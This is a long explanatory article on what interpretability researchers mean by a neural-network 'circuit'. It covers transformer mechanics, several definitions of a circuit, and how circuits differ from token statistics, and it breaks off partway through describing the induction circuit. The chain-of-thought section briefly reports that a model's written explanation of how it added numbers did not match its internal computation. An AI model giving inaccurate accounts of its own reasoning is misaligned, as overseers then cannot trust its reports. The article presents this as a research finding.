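# What interpretability researchers mean by a "circuit" in a neural network, and how it differs from a statistical pattern of tokens

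## What happens inside a language model when it predicts a token?

Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" to mean some of a neural network's parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out a function. A likely sequence of tokens, such as "thanks" followed by "for", is a regularity in text, whether people or a model wrote it. Anyone can find a likely sequence by counting words, but finding a circuit requires examining the model's internal computation.

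"Circuit" is a term used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs. Most mechanistic interpretability research is on transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and circuits are hard to understand without a rough idea of how a transformer gets from text to a prediction.

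### Tokens, scores and sampling

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English most tokens are close to whole words, while in other languages the pieces tend to be smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of the German word "Trägheit" (inertia), which is split into three tokens.

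The network's last step gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising *e* to those powers gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.49, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

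The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all four logits would not change them. The gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" about 1.35 times as likely (*e* to the power 0.3), however many other words the vocabulary holds. Circuit researchers therefore often measure a model's preference between two tokens by subtracting one logit from the other.

A decoding procedure outside the network then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always yields the same text, which is usually dull and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about eight times in a hundred. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by the temperature before the softmax. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44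 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95.

The chosen token is then added to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds of these runs, with a token drawn after each one. Circuits are part of the computation that turns the text into logits, so they don't include the draws.

### Predicting by counting

There is a much older way to get a probability for the next token, which is to count. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous *n* − 1 alone, using how often each continuation followed them in some body of text. The bigram model, where *n* is 2, looks back at a single token:

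P(next token | previous token) = count(previous token, next token) / count(previous token)

Suppose "for" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, followed by "the" 240 times and by "all" 30 times. The bigram probability of "the" after "for" is 240/1,000, or 0.24, and that of "all" is 0.03. A bigram model gives these same probabilities after "So long and thanks for" and after "She waited for", because it uses only the last word to predict the next one.

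A larger *n* helps. A 5-gram model would look back at "long and thanks for", which is most likely followed by "all". But counts quickly become sparse as *n* grows. Jurafsky and Martin tabulate word pairs from 9,332 queries about restaurants, and even among eight words they picked because they go together, half of the 64 possible pairs never occur. They note that the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences.

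Facts about how often tokens follow one another in a body of text are token statistics. An n-gram model is just a table of these statistics, and it makes predictions by looking them up, so there is not much inside it to investigate. A neural network also produces a probability for each possible next token, but it computes those probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic.

### Weights and activations

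The numbers in that arithmetic are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the activations as it processes each input.

An artificial neuron with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, then outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the neuron outputs 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2×1 − 1×4 = −2, so it outputs 0. The weights are the same in both cases, but the neuron's output, called its activation, changes with the inputs.

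Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which an algorithm sets during training. The algorithm runs the network on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and nudges every weight in the direction that makes that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token. If the right token was "all" and the network gave it a probability of 0.44, the error is about 0.82. At a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.11.

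A user can change a model's behaviour considerably by putting new instructions or worked examples in the prompt, but as Jurafsky and Martin explain, this changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. The weights therefore determine what a connection between two parts of the model can do, but researchers have to examine the activations to see whether it has any effect on a given prompt.

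### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, with one column of computation for each position. It first looks up each token in a table of weights, which holds one vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. In the original 2017 transformer, each embedding was 512 numbers long. The model also receives information about each token's position in the text, which many models supply at this point by adding a position vector to the embedding.

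The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later component reads from and writes to. Reading means multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, and writing means adding a result back in. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding the opposite.

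The components form 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention heads are the only components that bring in information from other positions. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", in which the verb has to be plural because of "keys". A model predicting that verb does so at the position of "cabinet", where the residual stream starts out with the embedding of a singular noun. The information it needs is three tokens back. A head can supply it as follows:

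1. From the stream at the current position ("cabinet"), the head computes a vector called the query. From the stream at every position up to and including the current one, it computes a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives one score per position.
3. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Positions further on in the text get no share.
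4. The head adds up the values in proportion to those shares, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet".

If "keys" gets a share of 0.8, then most of what the head adds at "cabinet" comes from the stream at "keys", and that may well include the noun being plural. Textbooks call these shares attention weights, which is confusing because they are activations, computed afresh for every input. Elhage and colleagues also observe that a head's computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what gets moved. Heads in the same layer run independently, and their outputs are added together.

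The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a longer one (2,048 numbers instead of 512 in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the stream. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons, and each works much like the toy neuron above. Barez and colleagues say that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

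After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

Newer models change the attention heads and MLPs, but these components still read from the residual stream and add to it. In Llama 3, groups of heads share their keys and values to save memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many small MLPs and run only a few on each token.

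### From a sum to a graph

Since every component adds its output to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can apply the unembedding to each term separately to see how much each component contributed to each logit.

For example, a toy model might have one head, one MLP and a stream that holds two numbers. Its unembedding might compute the logit of "all" as 0.2 times the first number plus 0.4 times the second, and the logit of "the" as 0.6 times the first plus 0.3 times the second.

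| Component | Adds to the stream | Logit of "all" | Logit of "the" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Head | (0, 2) | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| MLP | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Total | (0, 3) | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 |

The totals are the logits of "all" and "the" from the earlier example. With the embedding alone, "the" would win. The MLP does the most to tip the result towards "all", even though the head adds more to the logit of "all" itself. (Real transformers also rescale the vector before each component and before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation. The split into a sum is exact only if one holds that scaling fixed, and the formulas in this literature mostly leave it out.)

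The table doesn't show that the components also affect each other. The MLP read the stream after the head had written to it, so its (−1, 1) may depend on what the head wrote. To track these effects, researchers draw the network as a computational graph, in which the nodes are the parts that compute and the edges are outputs passed from one part to another. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw the edges so that when a component *f* takes the sum *a* + *b* as its input, one edge runs from *a* to *f* and another from *b* to *f*. The toy model has four nodes (the input, the head, the MLP and the output) and six edges, because the input feeds the other three nodes, the head feeds the MLP and the output, and the MLP feeds the output.

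Edges can skip layers because additions stay in the stream. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, any component can influence any later one, not just those in the next layer. This makes the graphs large even for small models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In the scheme Chen and colleagues describe, each head receives an edge from everything in earlier layers, each MLP receives an edge from everything in earlier layers and from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives an edge from every component. This gives 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, or 32,491 edges if a head's query, key and value are counted as separate destinations.

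The architecture determines this graph, which is the same for every prompt and behaviour. A circuit is a part of this graph, usually a small one.

### Removing a part

Researchers test whether a part of the graph matters for some behaviour by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something else, usually zero, its average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. If the behaviour changes, the part was contributing to it.

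A transformer has no blank value for an output, so researchers must choose a replacement, and their choice affects the result. This toy-model example assumes, for simplicity, that the MLP's output stays the same. Replacing the head's output with zero leaves (0, 1) in the stream and shrinks the lead of "all" over "the" from 0.3 to 0.1. If the head's average output is (0, 1), replacing its output with that average leaves (0, 2) and a lead of 0.2.

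In real models the effect can be much bigger. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that kept only the circuit for a prediction and replaced everything else. The model still made the same prediction in 33 percent of cases when the replacement was zero, and in 3 percent when it was a value from a different input. The 33 percent figure is less trustworthy because some components outside the circuit lower the predicted token's logit, so setting them to zero can raise that logit above its level in the intact model.

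## What is a circuit?

The current use of "circuit" goes back to March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an essay about an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. *Zoom In* claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The researchers called these three claims speculative. They modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

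Since then, researchers have used "circuit" for several related things, and they don't always say which one they mean.

### Features joined by weights

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Each node is a neuron or a direction (a fixed combination of the neurons in one layer). An edge joins each pair of nodes in adjacent layers and carries the weight between them. For directions *n*₁ and *n*₂, this weight is *n*₁*Wn*₂ᵀ, where *W* is the matrix of weights between their layers.

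For example, suppose one layer has two neurons and the next layer has two more. The first neuron connects to the later pair with weights of 2 and −1, and the second connects with weights of 0 and 3. The direction (1, 1), which counts both earlier neurons equally, connects to the second later neuron with a weight of −1 + 3 = 2.

The nodes are also supposed to be features, and a meaningful feature responds to a property of the input that a person could describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Since training fixes the weights, a circuit in this sense exists even when the network isn't processing an image.

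The essay's simplest example is a family of neurons called curve detectors, in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Most of their input comes from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers, but they also have many smaller weights whose role the researchers don't understand.

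InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small grid of weights at every location in an image. An early curve detector connects to a later one through a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the large positive weights in the grid trace out the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. So at each point along a long curve, a short piece of curve lying along the tangent increases the later neuron's activation. If the early detector has the opposing orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

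Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve crosses five of the 25 positions. At each of these five, the later neuron has a weight of 0.4 from the early detector with the matching orientation and −0.4 from the detector with the opposing orientation. If the matching detector has an activation of 1 at all five positions, it adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the later neuron's input. If the opposing detector has those activations instead, it adds −2, and the later neuron outputs zero.

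The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector, so someone who understands one curve detector can roughly predict the weights of the others. Even this circuit simplifies the network a little. The connection between the two layers has two steps, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of both steps together to get their grid. This ignores a nonlinear function between the steps.

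### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

A neuron could respond to curves without working in the way just described, so Olah and colleagues used evidence from both the neurons' responses and the circuit. Images optimised to activate these neurons showed curves, and the neurons did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. In the circuit, the weights amount to a sensible method for detecting curves, and the later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.

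For the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Circuits*, 2021) wrote the weights of a new network by hand, using the main ideas they had learned from InceptionV1's weights. They showed synthetic curves to both networks, and the hand-built neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did across a range of radii and orientations.

This shows that the method they described is enough to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. That alone wouldn't show that InceptionV1 uses the method, since very different weights can give similar outputs. But the researchers got the method from InceptionV1's weights, and the two pieces of evidence together are fairly convincing. The comparison is weaker evidence about photographs, where InceptionV1's neurons may sometimes respond to something other than a curve.

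The original family of curve detectors also had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes more curve detectors, which fill some of those gaps and which researchers could not see by examining one neuron at a time. Researchers found them using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. The circuit a researcher finds therefore depends partly on what they count as a node.

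Olah and colleagues also describe a circuit that spans four layers and recognises dog heads. One set of neurons responds to heads facing left, and a mirror-image set responds to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. The network could have used a cruder method that accepted any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced separate left and right pathways instead. They call this pattern "unioning over cases". It is a circuit motif, a term they borrowed from biology for a pattern that recurs in many circuits.

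Two older uses of "circuit" are easy to confuse with this one. In complexity theory, a Boolean circuit is a mathematical network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function of ones and zeros. *Embedding boolean circuits in a neural network* (Benson, 2026) shows that a neuron can act as such a gate. For example, a neuron that fires whenever A + B − 1.5 is above zero computes "A and B". In biology, a neural circuit is a group of connected nerve cells. *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (Dehghani, 2026) notes that scientists usually describe the standard types by what they do (a winner-take-all circuit selects one pattern of activity, for example). The paper represents them algebraically instead.

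### QK and OV circuits

Elhage and colleagues brought the word to transformers in 2021 and gave it a second meaning. They multiply together the two matrices that determine where a head gets information from, and likewise the two that determine what it moves, so that *W*_QK = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K and *W*_OV = *W*_O*W*_V. They then extend both products to the tokens by multiplying in the embedding matrix *W*_E and, in the second case, the unembedding matrix *W*_U:

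QK circuit = *W*_Eᵀ *W*_QK *W*_E

OV circuit = *W*_U *W*_OV *W*_E

Both results are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, "The keys to the cabinet" is followed by "are". The QK circuit's entry for "cabinet" and "keys" is the score that helps determine how strongly the head attends from "cabinet" to "keys". The OV circuit's entry for "are" and "keys" is the amount the head would add to the logit of "are" if it attended only to "keys".

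Suppose the OV entries for "keys" are 2 for "are" and −0.5 for "is", and the head puts 0.8 of its attention on "keys". Attending to "keys" then adds 1.6 to the logit of "are" and −0.4 to the logit of "is". This raises "are" relative to "is" by 2, which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 7.4. Elhage and colleagues report that models slightly larger than their toy ones often have heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words.

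"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating the QK and OV circuits separately. Suppose we run the model once and record how each head distributes its attention, which depends only on the QK circuits. We then run the model again with those attention patterns held fixed. In a model with attention heads and no MLPs, the logits are now a linear function of the tokens, so we can calculate each token's effect separately and add the effects up.

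The formulas are complete only for a model with a single layer of attention heads, and they leave out token positions and normalisation. In later layers, the stream at "keys" also holds whatever earlier heads have written there, which adds more terms to the QK circuit. Even in a one-layer model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV circuit of one head has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, because how it works is clear but nobody could hold it all in mind.

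Every attention head has a QK circuit and an OV circuit, even a head with random weights that does nothing useful. Researchers don't have to discover these circuits, but they do have to find out what they do in a particular head.

### A subgraph for a task

In most research on language models, "circuit" now has a third meaning, the part of a model that performs a particular task. Yao and Prakash (2024) date this change to 2022 in *Circuit Discovery*. They write that researchers had mostly studied particular features or neurons before then, and only afterwards began to trace the whole circuit for a task from input to output.

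A task here is a set of prompts and a measure of success. The most common task is indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people and the model has to finish it with the name of the one who receives something. A circuit's nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and they don't have to correspond to anything a person could name.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives a formal version. Researchers search for the smallest subgraph that keeps the model's performance within some margin ε of the original when they ablate everything else. This amounts to choosing a function *c* that gives every edge in the graph a 1 if it is in the circuit and a 0 if it isn't:

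*c* : *E* → {0, 1}

Sun calls the result a hard circuit. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges in the coarser of its two usual graphs, which gives 2^11,611 possible subgraphs, a number with almost 3,500 digits. Researchers can't check them all, so they use approximate methods.

The measure of success and the margin both affect which circuit researchers find. In the toy model, the embedding, the one head and the one MLP contribute −0.4, +0.2 and +0.5 to the lead of "all" over "the", so the intact model's lead is 0.3. Suppose a researcher can remove only the three edges that run into the output, by replacing what they carry with zero. If the margin ε is 0.05, the circuit needs all three edges. If ε is 0.25, either the head's edge or the MLP's edge is enough by itself, because they give leads of 0.2 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues also found many circuits for the same task in real models.

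### Soft circuits and sheaves

Sun avoids the choice between 0 and 1 by giving each edge a real number, which is the average change in performance when that edge alone is ablated:

*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(intact model)]

Here *L* measures performance, and the average is over the examples in the task. This is a soft circuit. In the toy model, if we measure performance by the lead of "all", the head's edge to the output gets −0.2, the MLP's gets −0.5, and the embedding's gets +0.4 because removing that edge increases the lead.

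Sun used soft circuits to study addition in gemma-2-2b, a language model whose graph has over 79,000 edges. Sun computed a soft circuit for each of 64 kinds of sum, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. To compare two circuits, Sun ranked the edges of each by importance and calculated the correlation between the rankings. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for a match, the 64 circuits fell into roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, even though the order doesn't affect the answer. The model was also better at sums with a longer first number, and in some cases swapping the order changed its accuracy by more than 20 percent.

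These results fit the idea that the model has no single method for all addition. But the number of groups depends heavily on the similarity threshold. At 0.4 there was only one group, and as the threshold approached 1, every kind of sum ended up with its own circuit. Whether two sums use the same circuit therefore depends on how similar researchers require the circuits to be.

The method behind soft circuits removes one edge at a time, so it can miss a very important edge that has a working substitute. Soft circuits also have no boundary, because every edge in the model is in the circuit to some degree. When Sun needed a hard circuit, Sun kept the 200 highest-scoring parts.

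A sheaf, by contrast, meets a stricter definition. It is a subgraph that contributes causally to a task and can also perform it in isolation. In many tests of a circuit, the edges outside it still carry values, such as their averages or their values on a different prompt. These values can include a lot of useful information, for example that the sentence calls for a name. Chen and colleagues explain that circuits found in this way usually fail when researchers set everything else to zero, so Yu and colleagues introduced the sheaf in 2025.

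One of Chen and colleagues' sheaves for indirect object identification contains 1,158 of the 32,491 edges in the finer graph of GPT-2 small, or 3.56 percent. With all the other edges set to zero, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every example, so the result did not depend on the rest of the model. It is less clear that a sheaf is a better guide to what the model normally does, because the other 96 percent of edges are never set to zero in ordinary use.

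### From all inputs to a single prompt

Some recent work narrows the scope to one prompt. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes a method that replaces every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 with transcoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce a component's behaviour using a small number of active features. The nodes of a "feature circuit" are features, much as in 2020, but the aim is to find the ones that produce a particular behaviour on a given prompt. Attribution graphs similarly estimate how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. The older senses remain in use, and *Tracing Feature Circuits* also uses "query-key circuit" as Elhage and colleagues did.

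The main uses compare as follows.

| Use | Nodes | Edges | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and weights (2020) | Neurons or directions | Weights between adjacent layers | All inputs |
| QK or OV circuit | Tokens at either end of a path through a head | Entries in a product of weight matrices | All inputs |
| Task circuit | Attention heads and MLPs | Outputs passed on, each kept or ablated | One task |
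| Soft circuit | Attention heads and MLPs | Outputs passed on, each with a score for importance | One task |
| Sheaf | Attention heads and MLPs | Outputs passed on, with all others set to zero | One task |
| Feature circuit or attribution graph | Features active on the prompt | Estimated effects of features on each other | One prompt |

All of these are parts of the network itself, whether its weights, its components or the features in its activations. They are also causal, so changing the circuit should change what the network does. Olah and colleagues use this as a test of understanding, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Researchers identify each circuit by its function, such as detecting a curve, moving information between tokens or choosing the right name.

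Researchers also use "circuit" somewhat loosely, to mean either the parts or the procedure they carry out. The distinction hardly matters for the curve detectors, because the weights make the procedure plain. It matters more for a list of 1,158 edges between heads and MLPs, which shows where a procedure happens but not what its steps are.

### Does a circuit have to be understandable?

Olah and colleagues' second claim is that researchers can rigorously study and understand circuits. Sun distinguishes circuit discovery, which means finding the subgraph responsible for a behaviour, from the separate task of explaining each part in a way that makes sense to humans. By that standard, a subgraph can be a circuit even if nobody can explain it.

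*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) treats understandability as a matter of degree. The researchers trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned these models to isolate the parts responsible for several simple tasks, and found that the neurons in those parts often corresponded to natural concepts. Their stated aim was to give models more understandable circuits, which assumes that ordinary models also have circuits, but ones that are harder to understand.

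Sun's usage seems better. If a circuit had to be understandable, a subgraph would become a circuit once somebody explained it, even though nothing in the network had changed. But under Sun's usage, "we found the circuit" can mean much less than it did for the curve detectors.

### What decides where a circuit ends?

*Zoom In* compares circuits to cells, which suggests that circuits are real units that researchers discover in a network, as biologists discovered cells. Alternatively, a circuit may be a researcher's summary of a computation that has no natural divisions.

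It is easy to find real connections and misidentify their function, as happened in one of the essay's own examples. Olah and colleagues described a neuron that detected cars by their wheels and windows. The next layer spread its output across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers took this as evidence of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find the circuit, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on the grounds that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination. He still treats circuits as more than summaries, arguing that a network's own neurons and circuits are its natural building blocks and that researchers should study them directly.

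*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests part of the dispute on six circuits from earlier research. If circuits are distinct units, a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in it, and it should contain nothing superfluous. Circuits that people had hard-coded into a model had the ideal properties, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees. This result would be expected if circuits are real units with blurred edges, but also if researchers had drawn the edges themselves.

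In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) lean towards the second view. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that predicted social emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods, including causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They propose treating any explanation as an estimate that has a stated uncertainty and must outperform specific alternatives. Circuits could still be real under this proposal, since real things can be estimated too, but a tidy diagram is not evidence that the network is neatly divided into parts.

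One weakness of treating a task circuit as a natural unit is that the researcher chooses the task. Training adjusts the weights to predict text in general, without a list of tasks. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead uses training to define the boundaries of circuits. It starts from "circuit Darwinism", the idea that training acts on circuits somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms. On this view, circuits are the units that training keeps or eliminates.

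CarolusRenniusVitellius at first treated how to distinguish one circuit from another as a detail to fill in later, but came to see it as the main problem. The predictions of circuit Darwinism depend on exactly what counts as a circuit, and the obvious definitions seem inconsistent with each other. The essay tentatively proposes working backwards, by looking for parts of the network that "live together, die together" during training and calling those a circuit.

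The essay describes this proposal as incomplete, but the proposal would give circuits a boundary that doesn't depend on which prompts researchers choose. That boundary might differ from the ones they draw now. Two heads that training always strengthened together would belong to the same circuit, even if ablating them affected different tasks.

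## How does a circuit differ from a likely chain of tokens?

A circuit is part of a network's computation, however researchers draw its boundaries. Informal descriptions of language models often omit that computation. In these descriptions, a model continues a text with whatever words usually come next, so its answer is just a likely chain of tokens.

The best-known version of this view is the "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities and without any reference to meaning.

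Bender and colleagues mainly argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, that training text contains only the forms, and that readers supply the meaning they seem to find in a model's output. This argument doesn't depend on how the network computes its predictions. They also distinguish transformers from n-gram models, noting that n-gram models usually use five words or fewer of context, while transformers use far more and can seem coherent for paragraphs. They recommend more research into how machines achieve their results. Still, "stitching together" observed sequences describes a mechanism, and in casual use people often repeat only that part of the argument.

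### Training, output and mechanism

The informal view runs together three claims:

- Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
- The model's output is a probability for every possible next token.
- The model gets these probabilities by recalling sequences that were frequent in its training text.

The claim about training is true, although developers usually train assistants further, for example by rewarding good answers. But it only describes which outputs training favours. If the training text contains many sums like "23 + 45 = 68", a network could reduce its error by storing the sums or by learning to add. A network that stored the sums and one that learned to add could have the same training, and the difference would only show up on sums the text didn't contain.

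The claim about output is also true, but many different mechanisms can produce a probability. A weather service that forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain may have simulated the physics of the atmosphere or looked up how often it rained after similar days, and you can't tell which from the percentage alone.

Only the claim about recall competes with a circuit account, because only that claim is about how the network gets from its input to its output. It could be true of some behaviours and false of others, even in the same network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to do both, using prompts that contained one of two cues. With one cue, the right answer was whatever token had followed the query token earlier in the prompt. With the other, the model had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table of token pairs memorised in training.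 Ablating components in six trained models showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. This difference could not have been found from the training objective or the kind of output, because each model had only one of each.

### Comparing the two ideas

| | Likely chain of tokens | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Text | Part of a network's computation |
| Where to find it | In a body of text or a model's output | In the weights and activations |
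| What a link means | One token often follows another | One component reads what another wrote |
| What supports it | Counts and predicted probabilities | Ablations and analysis of the weights |
| What it predicts if the model changes | Nothing about which change matters | Damage to the circuit should damage the behaviour |
| What it predicts if the input changes | New probabilities, if the text has counts for the new wording | The same behaviour, if the new input still sets off the same procedure |

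Each link in a chain of tokens is a conditional probability, and the probability of the whole chain is the product of its links. If "for" has a probability of 0.3 after "thanks", and "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "thanks for", then "for all" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.44, or about 0.13, after "thanks".

An edge in a circuit links two components. It doesn't have to connect neighbouring tokens or tokens that often occur together. For example, an attention head that helps a model choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" may connect "cabinet" to "keys".

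The same chain can also come from different circuits. A model might continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its weights store the fact, or because "Paris" appeared earlier in the prompt and an attention head copied it. A single copying circuit can produce many different chains, depending on the prompt.

The two ideas differ most in what researchers can predict from them when something changes, such as when someone deletes one attention head. A description of the circuit identifies the heads whose deletion should matter. The counts in the training text give no reason to expect one deletion to do more harm than another, because they stay the same whichever head is deleted.

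Or suppose someone replaces "keys" with an invented word, as in "The blickets to the cabinet". No text contains this phrase, so an n-gram model has to fall back on shorter runs such as "the cabinet", which would favour "is". If a circuit moves the information that the subject is plural, the model should still favour "are", provided its earlier layers treat "blickets" as plural.

### Why written reasoning isn't a circuit

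Many models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text is a sequence of tokens, each drawn after a separate run of the network. The circuits are in the computation within those runs, so the text is not a record of the mechanism, although the name can make it sound like one.

The written steps affect the answer because each later run of the model takes them as input. If someone changes "so the total is 12" to "so the total is 13" and lets the model continue, the final answer may change too. That change would show that the text is one of the causes of the answer, as a user's prompt is, but not which heads read the number or what the MLPs did with it. To learn that, researchers have to keep the text fixed and intervene on the network.

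A chain of thought could also describe one method while the network uses another. For example, researchers found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the one, but its internal features did something different.

### Repeating random tokens

A simple test distinguishes recall of frequent sequences from at least one other mechanism. Researchers can draw tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, repeat the sequence exactly, and measure how well the model predicts each token in the combined text.

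On the first pass, the best strategy is to give every token a probability of 1/50,000. The error is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats (the unit for errors measured with natural logarithms). A model that used statistics from ordinary text would do worse on average, because it would give extra probability to plausible continuations, which are no more likely than other tokens when tokens are drawn at random.

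These statistics don't help on the second pass either. If the row contains "violet" followed by "seven", the number of times "seven" follows "violet" in the training text is the same on both passes, so a model that had only a table of these counts would do equally badly on both.

Transformers do far better on the second pass. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights and tested it on 1,000 sequences of this kind. Each had 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and the model had to predict the missing 25th. After 5,000 training steps, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would succeed 0.002 percent of the time.

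*Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024), a tutorial from the software project Penzai, says that this small Google model tends to do poorly on uniformly random tokens because they look nothing like natural text. The tutorial therefore uses a repeated row of 20 random digits. The model's accuracy was around 5 to 10 percent on the first pass, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. After the first four digits of the second pass, it rose to around 80 to 100 percent. This is the same jump in accuracy, though in only one example.

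The result rules out a fixed table of frequent sequences as the explanation for this behaviour. The model could still be using the statistics of the prompt, where "seven" came after "violet" once and nothing else did. But to use them, the network needs a procedure that can find an earlier occurrence of any token and pick out the token that followed it, which a stored list of pairs can't do.

Next-token training explains why a network would learn such a procedure. Ordinary text often repeats phrases, such as "the Dursleys" in a Harry Potter book or "public static void" in Java code. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7 percent of the tokens in their training data completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. A network that learns to copy from earlier in the text can therefore reduce its error on a large share of ordinary tokens, and the same skill works on random ones. Makou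 and colleagues found no reliable evidence that five models used different computations to copy rare and common tokens.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood explanation for this copying is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in different layers. Given a prompt of the form A B ... A, it predicts B. In the prompt "violet seven cork lamp violet", for example, A is "violet" and B is "seven".

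1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head works at every position. At "seven" it attends one position back, to "violet", and writes into the residual stream at "seven" that the token before it was "violet". At "cork" it writes that the token before was "seven", and so on.
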